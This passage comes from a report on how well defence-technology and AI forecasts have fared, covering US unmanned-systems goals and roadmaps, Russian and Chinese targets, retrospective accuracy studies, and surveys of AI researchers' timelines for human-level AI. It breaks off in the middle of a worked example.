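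The dates set for these goals were targets rather than forecasts. Senator John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, backed the goals but conceded that the services would be starting from scratch. He thought that "laying down a marker" would push them towards unmanned warfare, as Cole (2000) reported in *Warplanes*.

In section 220, Congress made the one-third shares "a goal of the Armed Forces" and set no penalty for missing the dates, though people often call the section a mandate. Congress did order the Secretary of Defense to submit demonstration schedules and cost estimates running to 2030, and it reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for the work.

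### How the one-third goals turned out

Congress defined both fleets narrowly. The deep-strike fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft able to penetrate working enemy air defences. The unmanned aircraft could be autonomous or remotely controlled but had to be recoverable and reusable, which ruled out cruise missiles. The ground fleet included only combat vehicles the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems, a programme to equip its brigades with new armoured vehicles, drones and ground robots on a single network.

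A fleet with *M* crewed aircraft needs *M*/2 unmanned ones to be one-third unmanned. The Air Force had roughly 50 F-117s and 21 B-2s, so it needed about 36 unmanned aircraft. The act's minimum of 30 would have made the fleet 30% unmanned, slightly short of the goal.

By 2010 the Air Force had retired the F-117 and lost one B-2 in a crash. Adding ten unmanned aircraft would have made the remaining force one-third unmanned, but the Air Force had none of the required kind, at least none it has acknowledged. The Pentagon had ended its joint programme for such aircraft in 2006 and left the Navy to continue with a demonstrator. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, could drop bombs but was too slow and too visible on radar to survive modern air defences.

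A looser count makes it look as if Congress's one-third goal was nearly met on time. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2012 that 31% of all American military aircraft were unmanned, up from 5% in 2005. But most of these were Ravens, small reconnaissance drones that soldiers launch by hand and that could not have struck a defended target.

The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, so in 2015 the Army had no combat vehicles of the kind the act describes, and the share that was unmanned could not be calculated. The tanks and infantry fighting vehicles it did have all had crews. Army acquisition chief Heidi Shyu conceded that the service would fall well short of the ground goal, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult,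 though robots had been useful for certain jobs such as neutralising roadside bombs.

### The Pentagon's roadmaps

Pentagon planners set out their plans for the next 25 years in "roadmaps", which they revised every few years. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* combined previously separate plans for aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. It repeated the one-third goals and stated that the department had taken "positive steps" towards them, but its discussion of the goals includes no count of unmanned strike aircraft or combat vehicles.

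According to a 2008 Department of Defense briefing, Congress had also asked for schedules for replacing manned systems with unmanned ones and an assessment of progress towards the one-third goals. The department gave an interim answer that its existing policies were already well aligned with what Congress intended. Congress had not been entirely consistent, since its authorisation act for fiscal 2006 had restricted new unmanned aircraft programmes. A year later it had to clarify that the restriction did not apply to aircraft already under contract or paid for.

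The 2007 roadmap also contains the planned budget, which was a better guide to the next few years than the text. The department planned to spend $24.3 billion on unmanned systems in fiscal years 2007 to 2013, with 89% going to aircraft, 8% to ground vehicles and 3% to vessels. Aircraft purchases were spread fairly evenly, with 29% of the money in the last two of the seven years, compared with 75% for ground vehicles. Money in the last years of a budget plan is the easiest to postpone because few contracts have been signed for it, so the plan was much weaker evidence for future purchases of ground robots by the Army than for purchases of aircraft.

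Planners set their longer-range dates by working backwards from a desired future. According to a 2009 Department of Defense briefing, they began that year's roadmap with a vision of what unmanned systems should do, assessed the strengths they could build on and the risks in the way, and then recommended actions. A council of senior officers who approve military requirements endorsed the result. This is a reasonable way to coordinate spending, but it didn't require anyone to state how probable a date was. RAND's panels had given the years by which they thought developments had a 50% chance of occurring.

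Later editions kept the same general direction. In its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, the department acknowledged that its systems still needed a great deal of human interaction, and it wanted more autonomy to save manpower and depend less on permanent high-speed radio links. The 2013 edition envisaged "gradually reducing the degree of human control" (quoted in a conference talk by Galdorisi, 2021). By then planners expected less money over the next five years, according to Defense One's *Pentagon plan calls for smarter, networked drones across air, sea and land* (2014). The edition for 2017 to 2042 came out only in August 2018 (USNI News, *Pentagon Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap 2017-2042*, 2018). In it, the department expected robots to develop from tools into full teammates (quoted in Route Fifty, *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems*, 2018).

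A forecast that human control will gradually decrease is unlikely to be wrong, because almost any progress confirms it. The armed forces lacked an account of how to bring about that decrease. The Naval Research Advisory Committee (2012), a panel advising the Navy, observed that leaders had made autonomy a high priority but that specific pathways for introducing it "have not been identified".

The Air Force looked furthest ahead, in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. Its planners expected to move from one crew per aircraft to one pilot supervising several, and eventually to swarms. They expected humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and thought that aircraft might one day make combat decisions without human input if law and policy allowed it. The Air Force's most immediate target was 50 round-the-clock patrols by Predators and Reapers in 2011. It met that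 target, which required more aircraft and crews but no new autonomy. In 2012 it dropped the MQ-X, its planned successor to the Reaper.

### Four goals and their dates

The roadmaps' structure changed between editions, which makes a single goal hard to follow and means that a missed date can be dropped without explanation. The 2007 edition charts missions for each domain on a timeline from 2005 to 2030. The Department of Defense's *FY 2009-2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) organises its vision around military functions such as logistics and protection. The list of tables in the department's 2017 edition has one plan each for interoperability, autonomy, secure networks and human-machine collaboration, and none for a particular domain.

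Individual programmes and officials' statements have firmer dates. The table tracks one target in each of four domains. The surface target was one official's stated hope rather than an approved schedule.

| Domain | Goal | Successive dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | A strike and surveillance drone operating from aircraft carriers | 2018, then 2020 | The Navy turned the project into a tanker in 2016, due in 2024, and had not fielded it by the end of 2021 |
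| Ground | A first Army brigade with the robots of Future Combat Systems | 2010, then 2014, then 2015 | The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 |
| Sea surface | Flotillas of unmanned ships in the western Pacific and the Persian Gulf | 2021 | The Navy had a handful of large prototypes in 2021 and first sent a group of them to Japan in 2023 |
| Undersea | Delivery of the first Orca, a very large robot submarine | December 2020 | Boeing delivered a test vehicle in December 2023 |

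The Orca was three years late even though its contract dated only from 2019, so a short horizon did not guarantee accuracy. The two programmes with the longest histories never delivered what was planned. An average of the delays would understate the problem because it would leave out cancelled programmes, which have no delivery date.

The air row also does not show a technical success. The Navy's X-47B demonstrator landed itself on a carrier in July 2013, so the flying was feasible well before the first target date. The Navy then argued with Congress over whether the operational aircraft should be a stealthy bomber or a cheaper scout, and finally decided it most needed a tanker.

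Fighter combat shows a similar gap between demonstration and fielding. The 2005 aircraft roadmap showed unmanned aircraft taking over work from F-15s and F-16s between 2020 and 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, this surprised people, who had thought unmanned air combat was much further off. In August 2020 a computer program won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA. No air force had an unmanned fighter in regular service at the end of 2021.

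### Why aircraft moved first

An aircraft at 5,000 metres meets very few obstacles, but a ground vehicle has to tell tall grass from a rock hidden in it and a puddle from a ditch. Shadows confused DARPA's autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s, and ground vehicles still had trouble interpreting terrain a generation later. According to the *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (2011), a briefing published through NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the unmanned vehicles of the time followed fixed rules and could carry out fairly simple missions but did badly in complex, uncertain surroundings.

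Remote control is also harder on the ground. In open air, doubling the distance cuts a radio signal's strength by a factor of 4. Near the ground, the reflection from the surface partly cancels the direct signal, so at longer ranges doubling the distance cuts its strength by a factor of about 16. Hills and buildings can weaken it further. A drone that loses its link can usually keep flying a set route or return to base, but a robot tank has to stop, perhaps in view of the enemy, or drive on by itself.

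Safety was another obstacle for the Army. Armoured vehicles manoeuvre close to their own infantry and often near civilians, while a commander can reserve a block of airspace for drones. American aviation rules restricted military drones at home but mattered much less over Iraq and Afghanistan.

Existing programmes increased the difference. The Predator had already completed its demonstrations when the wars of 2001 and 2003 began, so the Air Force could buy more of a working aircraft. The Army had tied its larger robots to Future Combat Systems, so they depended on the success of that programme's network and crewed vehicles. Small bomb-disposal robots did not depend on the programme. They moved slowly, did one job and had an operator nearby, and by October 2006 they had responded to more than 11,000 incidents involving improvised bombs. But wartime purchases did not guarantee a permanent place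 in the force. The Department of Defense wrote in its 2013 roadmap that systems fielded for urgent needs still had to be expanded and fitted into the services' regular programmes.

Aircraft led in the number of unmanned systems in use, but undersea vehicles had to navigate with less human control. Radio barely penetrates seawater and sound carries little data, so even a simple survey vehicle has to navigate alone for long stretches. The small undersea vehicles that the US Navy used to search for mines at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in 2003 navigated more autonomously than the Predators overhead, which had crews flying them. A forecaster who judges autonomy by the number of systems in use will therefore rank the domains in the wrong order.

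### Autonomy as software

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, challenged this focus on vehicles in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its members argued that autonomy is mainly software and that the services should buy it separately from the vehicle. They also wanted to abandon the "levels of autonomy" scales popular with planners, because a system may need close supervision in one phase of a mission and very little in another. In the board's view, no system is fully autonomous, because people always set its task and limits at some level.

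In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board distinguished autonomy "in motion", in robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", in software that plans or advises. The study proposed projects ranging from planning air operations to clearing mines with underwater vehicles. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, an example of autonomy at rest, to recognise objects in drone footage. Analysts were using its software by December, eight months later, which was faster than any vehicle in the roadmaps went from approval to operational use.

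Both studies attributed much of the difficulty to testing and trust. A commander has to know when a machine will fail, and an operator who can't tell what it is doing will either switch it off or rely on it too much. Conventional testing checks a system against a list of requirements, but an autonomous vehicle can encounter more situations than anyone can list.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without such a failure. This assumes a constant rate of *r* dangerous failures per hour. The chance of running *n* hours without one is then e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The result applies only to the conditions of the test, and testers may have to start again after a major software update. For software that keeps learning in use, the board wanted testing to continue throughout the system's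 life.

If autonomy is software, an old drone can acquire a new function overnight, but permission to use it may take years. The roadmaps' dates for when platforms enter service therefore can't be used to predict either event. The board was more convincing about the causes of delay than about its length, because it offered no general method for estimating how long it would take to build trust.

### Russian and Chinese targets

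American planners often cited a Russian target of making 30% of the country's military equipment robotic by 2025, but the evidence for it is thin. The 30% figure comes from press reports of officials' statements. The Russian defence ministry did approve a programme for developing advanced military robotics up to 2025, and officials discussed it openly, but the full text is not public. Some Western accounts gave the target as 30% of "combat power" by 2030.

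The unmanned share of a force can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by equipment or by combat power. A force with 1,000 drones at $50,000 each and 1,000 tanks at $4 million each is 50% unmanned by number but about 1% by cost. Nobody can say whether Russia met its target, because it has published neither a definition nor an inventory. By 2025 it was using large numbers of drones, but its tanks and combat aircraft still had crews.

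There is better evidence about the Uran-9, a Russian armed robot vehicle the size of a small tank. Russia tested it in Syria, and Russian military researchers described the results at a conference in 2018. Operators lost contact with it 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. They could control it only from a few hundred metres away, although its makers had promised several kilometres. The defence ministry still accepted it for service in 2019.

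In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also sets a target for the value of the AI industry at each date, reaching more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030. It mentions military uses and calls for closer ties between civilian and military research, but its measurable targets are economic and it gives no number of robot weapons.

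China's armed forces have a separate timetable. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that they should be largely modernised by 2035 and world-class by the middle of the century. He also called for faster "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for spreading AI through weapons, command and logistics. The party later added a goal for 2027, the army's centenary, and listed intelligentisation among the things to develop by then. The published texts set a direction and several deadlines for modernisation in general, though commentators sometimes combine them into a promise of an AI-driven army by 2027 or 2035. The texts don't define how much AI a force needs to count as intelligentised, so Beijing can decide for itself when it has succeeded.

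### The battlefield of 2040

In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published *The Future of the Battlefield* to accompany its *Global Trends 2040* report. The council had no programme to defend, and the paper set no targets. It treated autonomy as one of four areas of change in warfare, alongside connectivity, lethality and sustainability. According to the paper, armies would gain as much from linking sensors to weapons and processing information quickly as from removing crews from vehicles.

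This makes the paper broader than the roadmaps and harder to score. A judgement that autonomous systems are likely to play a larger role by 2040 does not specify which systems, whose forces or how much larger. American intelligence analysts have a standard under which "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, which would be enough for a Brier score if the event were precisely defined.

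## How accurate defence technology forecasts proved, 2000 to 2025

Writers in the 1990s made many predictions about war in 2020, some of them specific enough to check. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 of them and put their average accuracy at 76%. At the time, Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director.

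### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti searched works published between 1990 and 2000 and kept five sources that gave technical details and a clear date. Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer, wrote a thriller set in 2020. Richard Newman collected forecasts for the magazine *US News & World Report*, and Michael Vickers wrote a report for a Washington think tank. General Robert Scales described the findings of Army After Next, a project in which officers imagined future ground warfare. A book published in 2000 by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution was the largest source and contributed to 33 of the statements.

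The two researchers rewrote each forecast as a short statement, for example that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technology, and anything too vague or secret to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if the research goes well" became a prediction that it would happen.

Ten senior civilian Army scientists then marked the statements in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Each statement received at least four marks, and there were 637 in all. A statement earned full marks if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had proved a complete system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into operational use, even experimentally. Where raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave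 extra weight to the most knowledgeable raters and to clear published evidence.

The average mark was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) scored at least half. The highest figure, 89%, is the share of statements that pointed to a field where researchers had made significant progress and still had funding. This test is lenient, because a forecast of commercial fusion power could have passed it in most decades since the 1950s.

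In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Only 59 statements in their data scored more than half, so the accuracy is 73% if half-true forecasts count as misses.

### What a forecast had to do to pass

The raters knew what engineers had built by 2018 when they interpreted the forecasts. Kott and Perconti acknowledged that many forecasts were vague and that raters had to guess what the forecaster had meant. Someone who knows which systems exist can easily read a vague forecast as a description of one of them. A stricter study would have had one group decide what would count as a correct forecast before another group looked up the outcome. The raters also worked for the Army, and the results help to justify its long-term research budget.

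Some forecasts were easy to get right because they described things that already existed. Peters's 1991 novel had drones serving as scouts, but Israel had already used them that way in Lebanon in 1982. O'Hanlon expected satellites and radar aircraft such as JSTARS to track enemy forces, and JSTARS had done so in the 1991 Gulf War. The list also includes opposing forecasts, one of which is likely to prove correct whatever happens. For example, O'Hanlon predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have a laser weapon, while Peters and Newman expected aircraft to shoot down other aircraft with lasers. It is hard to say how much skill a score of 76% represents without knowing how well an uninformed guesser would have done on the same list.

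The researchers chose their sources and statements after most of the outcomes were known, which could have favoured successful forecasters. They called some of Peters's inventions uncannily accurate, and they would have been less likely to notice a thriller that got 2020 badly wrong. But there is no sign that they dropped failures on purpose. They kept the forecast of a combat vehicle that skims above uneven ground, and they removed caveats, which made the forecasts harder to satisfy. They considered it more serious that they had not counted the important technologies that none of the forecasters predicted. An army can suffer as much from one of those as from a predicted weapon that never arrives.

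Kott and Perconti did not test whether technologies had been fielded, because armies often wait for a war before fielding something new. This is a reasonable way to study technology, but the 76% therefore cannot be used as a success rate for forecasts of adoption. For example, seven of nine raters gave the robotic scout vehicle full marks, although the Army had by then completely missed Congress's goal for unmanned ground combat vehicles.

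In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott argued that people should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. Yet the forecasts in his study a year earlier included robotic scouts and networks linking sensors to weapons, both central to that programme. An army that trusted those forecasts could well have started the programme when the US Army did. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes such mistakes partly to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. It also blames the American forces' "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding.

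A technology can also arrive many years early and still pass Kott and Perconti's test. They contrast their result with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found a success rate of only 14% for forecasts more than ten years ahead. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the event would have to happen between about 2013 and 2027. A drone that appeared in 2002 would fail this test, although it would pass Kott and Perconti's. The 14% is therefore the more relevant figure for a planner deciding when to set aside money.

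### Why forecasts about computing did better

The raters' marks differed widely between types of technology.

| Category | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons that hit targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons that hit targets in direct view | 0.50 |

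The 38 statements in the first three rows averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, or 35 times in 1,000 if half-true statements count as misses. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence for a real difference, because they treat the statements as independent when several of those on command and control describe much the same thing, a shared live picture of the battlefield.

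A similar gap appeared in a much older set of forecasts. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate the forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45% passed overall, compared with about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field. The experts gave some of their best marks to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation, mining by nuclear explosion and cheap ground-based missile defence.

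Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They gave the "less likely" innovations on a second list even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser (2016) argued in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they must have given the items on the main list more than 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Kahn and Wiener disclaimed any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future, but he still thought they meant the list as predictions.

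The largest check of past forecasts was done for the Pentagon. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, reported on 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Her team found 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. But Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would prove accurate, so a forecast made with a good method can still easily be wrong.

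Mullins also worked on the 2013 study with Fye and colleagues. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to predict events too early as too late. Those about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data.

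Albright suggested that computer costs had already been falling and performance rising steadily by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This explains the results for cheap sensors and fast processors better than those for robots, which also need engines, armour and the ability to cross rough ground. Part of the gap in Kott and Perconti's results may also come from wording. A prediction that soldiers will share data over a network can come true in many more ways than a prediction that aircraft will carry electromagnetic guns.

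### O'Hanlon marks his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's book of 2000 supplied statements for Kott and Perconti's list, but its main forecasts were about the speed of change. He wanted to test the popular claim that a "revolution in military affairs" was about to transform warfare. For 29 types of technology, he considered the limits set by physics, read the research literature and consulted experts, some of them at American weapons laboratories. He then gave each technology one of three grades for its likely progress by 2020:

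- **Moderate:** performance improves by a few per cent, or at most a couple of tens of per cent.
- **High:** performance improves by perhaps 50 to 100%.
- **Revolutionary:** the technology makes it possible to do important battlefield tasks that nobody could previously attempt.

Eighteen years later, O'Hanlon reviewed his own forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* and changed ten of the ratings.

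| Grade in 2000 | Number of technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | Seven moved down to moderate, and robotics moved up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles moved up to high |

O'Hanlon concluded that events had generally borne out his cautious view. That is fair for the technologies he expected to change least or most, but all eight of his in-between "high" forecasts were wrong by his own revised grades. Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised grades, while his own forecasts matched 19. But it would also have missed the revolutions in computing and robotics, so the number of matches is a poor measure of a forecast's usefulness.

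He blamed his mistake about robotics partly on studying technologies one at a time. Drones improved because small computers, sensors and other components became available together, and the wars after 2001 gave American forces urgent reasons to use them. By 2018 the Pentagon had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles. His other large mistake was about cyber vulnerability. He had foreseen better computers, but not that armed forces would build exploitable weaknesses into so many of their own systems. In both cases, he found it harder to predict what military organisations would do with a technology than how the technology would develop.

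In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon added ten categories, including AI, and expected faster change than before. He rated both AI and "robotics and autonomous systems" as revolutionary.

O'Hanlon's grade for robotics looks sound as of 2026, less than a third of the way through the forecast period. Ukraine and Russia use small drones to watch and strike along the front on a scale no army could have attempted in 2018, when he described robotics as important but confined to niches. The evidence for autonomy is weaker, because people still fly most of those drones. Because O'Hanlon put robots and autonomy in one category, the forecast could come true through remote control alone.

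The grade for AI is harder to judge. Software such as Maven speeds up image analysis and targeting, but people could already do both. For now, "high" would be a safer grade than "revolutionary", based on what armed forces routinely use. Wider use of AI agents that plan and carry out parts of an operation could change that well before 2040.

### Eight centuries of small arms

Trend extrapolation did well in Mullins's study, and Kott has tried to apply it to weapons. The difficulty is finding something to measure. The energy of a bullet or arrow, for example, has risen and fallen over the centuries without following a simple curve. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, therefore combined four properties of more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles, into one score:

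score = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*^2 × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39

Here *V* is the projectile's speed in metres per second, *D* the effective range in metres, *M* the projectile's mass in kilograms and *R* the number of shots per minute. The researchers chose the exponents and a growth curve together, so that the scores would follow the curve as closely as possible:

log₁₀(score) = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

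For 2050 the curve gives 6.97. The best existing weapon in their data scored 6.18, so they forecast a rise of about 0.8, roughly a sixfold increase on this logarithmic scale. They then asked whether known research could deliver it. Bullets that fly 10% faster would add 0.08, bullets 80% heavier would add 0.16, and computerised sights that extend the effective range by 70% would add 0.54. These total 0.78, so most of the expected improvement in rifles depends on computerised sights.

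The regularity arises partly because the researchers designed the score to be regular. When they tried other growth curves, the exponent for rate of fire ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. The chosen curve also overestimates recent weapons. It gives 6.55 for 2019, well above the best weapon's 6.18, so almost half of the forecast rise should already have happened by then. This gap may mean that progress is slowing.

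Kott found a simpler pattern in a broader group of weapons aimed directly at a target, from bows in 1300 to modern tanks. His measure was based mainly on the energy a weapon can direct at its target in a given time, relative to the weapon's total mass. It doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that.

A trend like this can show whether a military requirement is realistic. If an army asks for an eightfold improvement within 15 years, it is asking for three doublings in the time one has usually taken. The curve gives only a rough range because individual weapons are scattered widely around it, and Kott and colleagues warned against using their small-arms score as a design guide. It also cannot show which design will succeed or how many an army will buy. Autonomy is even harder to extrapolate because a weapon's ability to tell a soldier from a farmer has no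 agreed unit and no long record of measurements.

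## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Machine intelligence, like autonomy, has no agreed unit of measurement, so people who want to know when human-level AI will arrive have mostly asked researchers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They planned to use the answers in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience.

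### Four groups of experts

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much harder standard, doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" so that the questionnaire would not be associated with a particular camp. They asked respondents by what year the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI.

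| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
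| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The median dates for all respondents were 2022 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom summarised the 50% date as 2040 to 2050, the range of the four groups' medians.

The overall figure of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, who sent 72 of the 170 replies. They believed AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence and had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised. If each group counted equally, the median of the four group medians would be 2049.

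Twenty-eight respondents answered "never" when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians, so the 2075 date reflects only respondents who thought the chance would reach 90% at some point.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". If many sceptics did the same, the survey's dates would be too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got answers from three. Those answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three are too few to rule it out.

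Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. The last three together produced the language models of the 2020s. Most respondents did not consider neural networks a leading contributor, even in the year when these networks began to win image-recognition contests.

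Earlier polls gave very different answers. In 2006, at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 81% answered either "more than 50 years" or "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave median dates of 2030 for machines passing the school exams of nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test (being taken for human in conversation), and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

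The first of these dates was too late, since language models were passing exams meant for adults by 2023. The Turing test date also looks too late. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and GPT-4.5 for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A test with longer conversations and expert judges would be harder for a model to pass.

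### Was human-level AI always 25 years away?

Müller and Bostrom warned that, whatever the year, people tend to predict that AI will arrive in about 25 years. The best-known evidence for this is *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

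Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, found that this comparison was mistaken because it used a spreadsheet column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of dates did not depend on that column. However, the collection consisted of statements people had chosen to publish, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has less reason to write about it. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach researchers who have never published a date.

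### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace's team has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times. The team invites everyone with an available email address who published in the previous year at certain leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The December 2024 results came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

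| Survey | Published at | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 5 conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 5 conferences and a journal | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The response rate for December 2024 counts all 2,052 replies. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In each survey, only some respondents answered any given question. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would.

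The wait researchers forecast for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. Over those eight years, the forecast arrival date moved 19 years earlier, so these surveys don't fit the old joke that AI is always 25 years away.

Most of the change came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The change is too large to be chance, and new respondents do not explain it, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

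The dates for HLMI have never moved later, but this is a weak reason to take a few more years off the latest figure. If a date were equally likely to move either way, three successive moves would be in the same direction a quarter of the time. And if researchers could see that new evidence was going to bring their date forward, they should have brought it forward already.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 as the date when machines could work in most professions as well as a typical person. In December 2024, researchers gave 2042 for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that researchers now expect machines to reach a much harder threshold at about the date once given for an easier one.

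### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts converts these into a single date as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers. It gives that person's chance that HLMI will exist after any number of years.
2. For each future year, take the average of everyone's chances.
3. Read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

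The fitted curves are gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches into the future. Two numbers can't usually match three answers exactly, so the program looks for the closest fit. In the simplest gamma distribution, the chance that the event has happened after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

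where *m* is the median wait. Suppose three invented respondents give answers that follow this formula:

| Respondent | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Chance within 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 10 | 33 | 85% |
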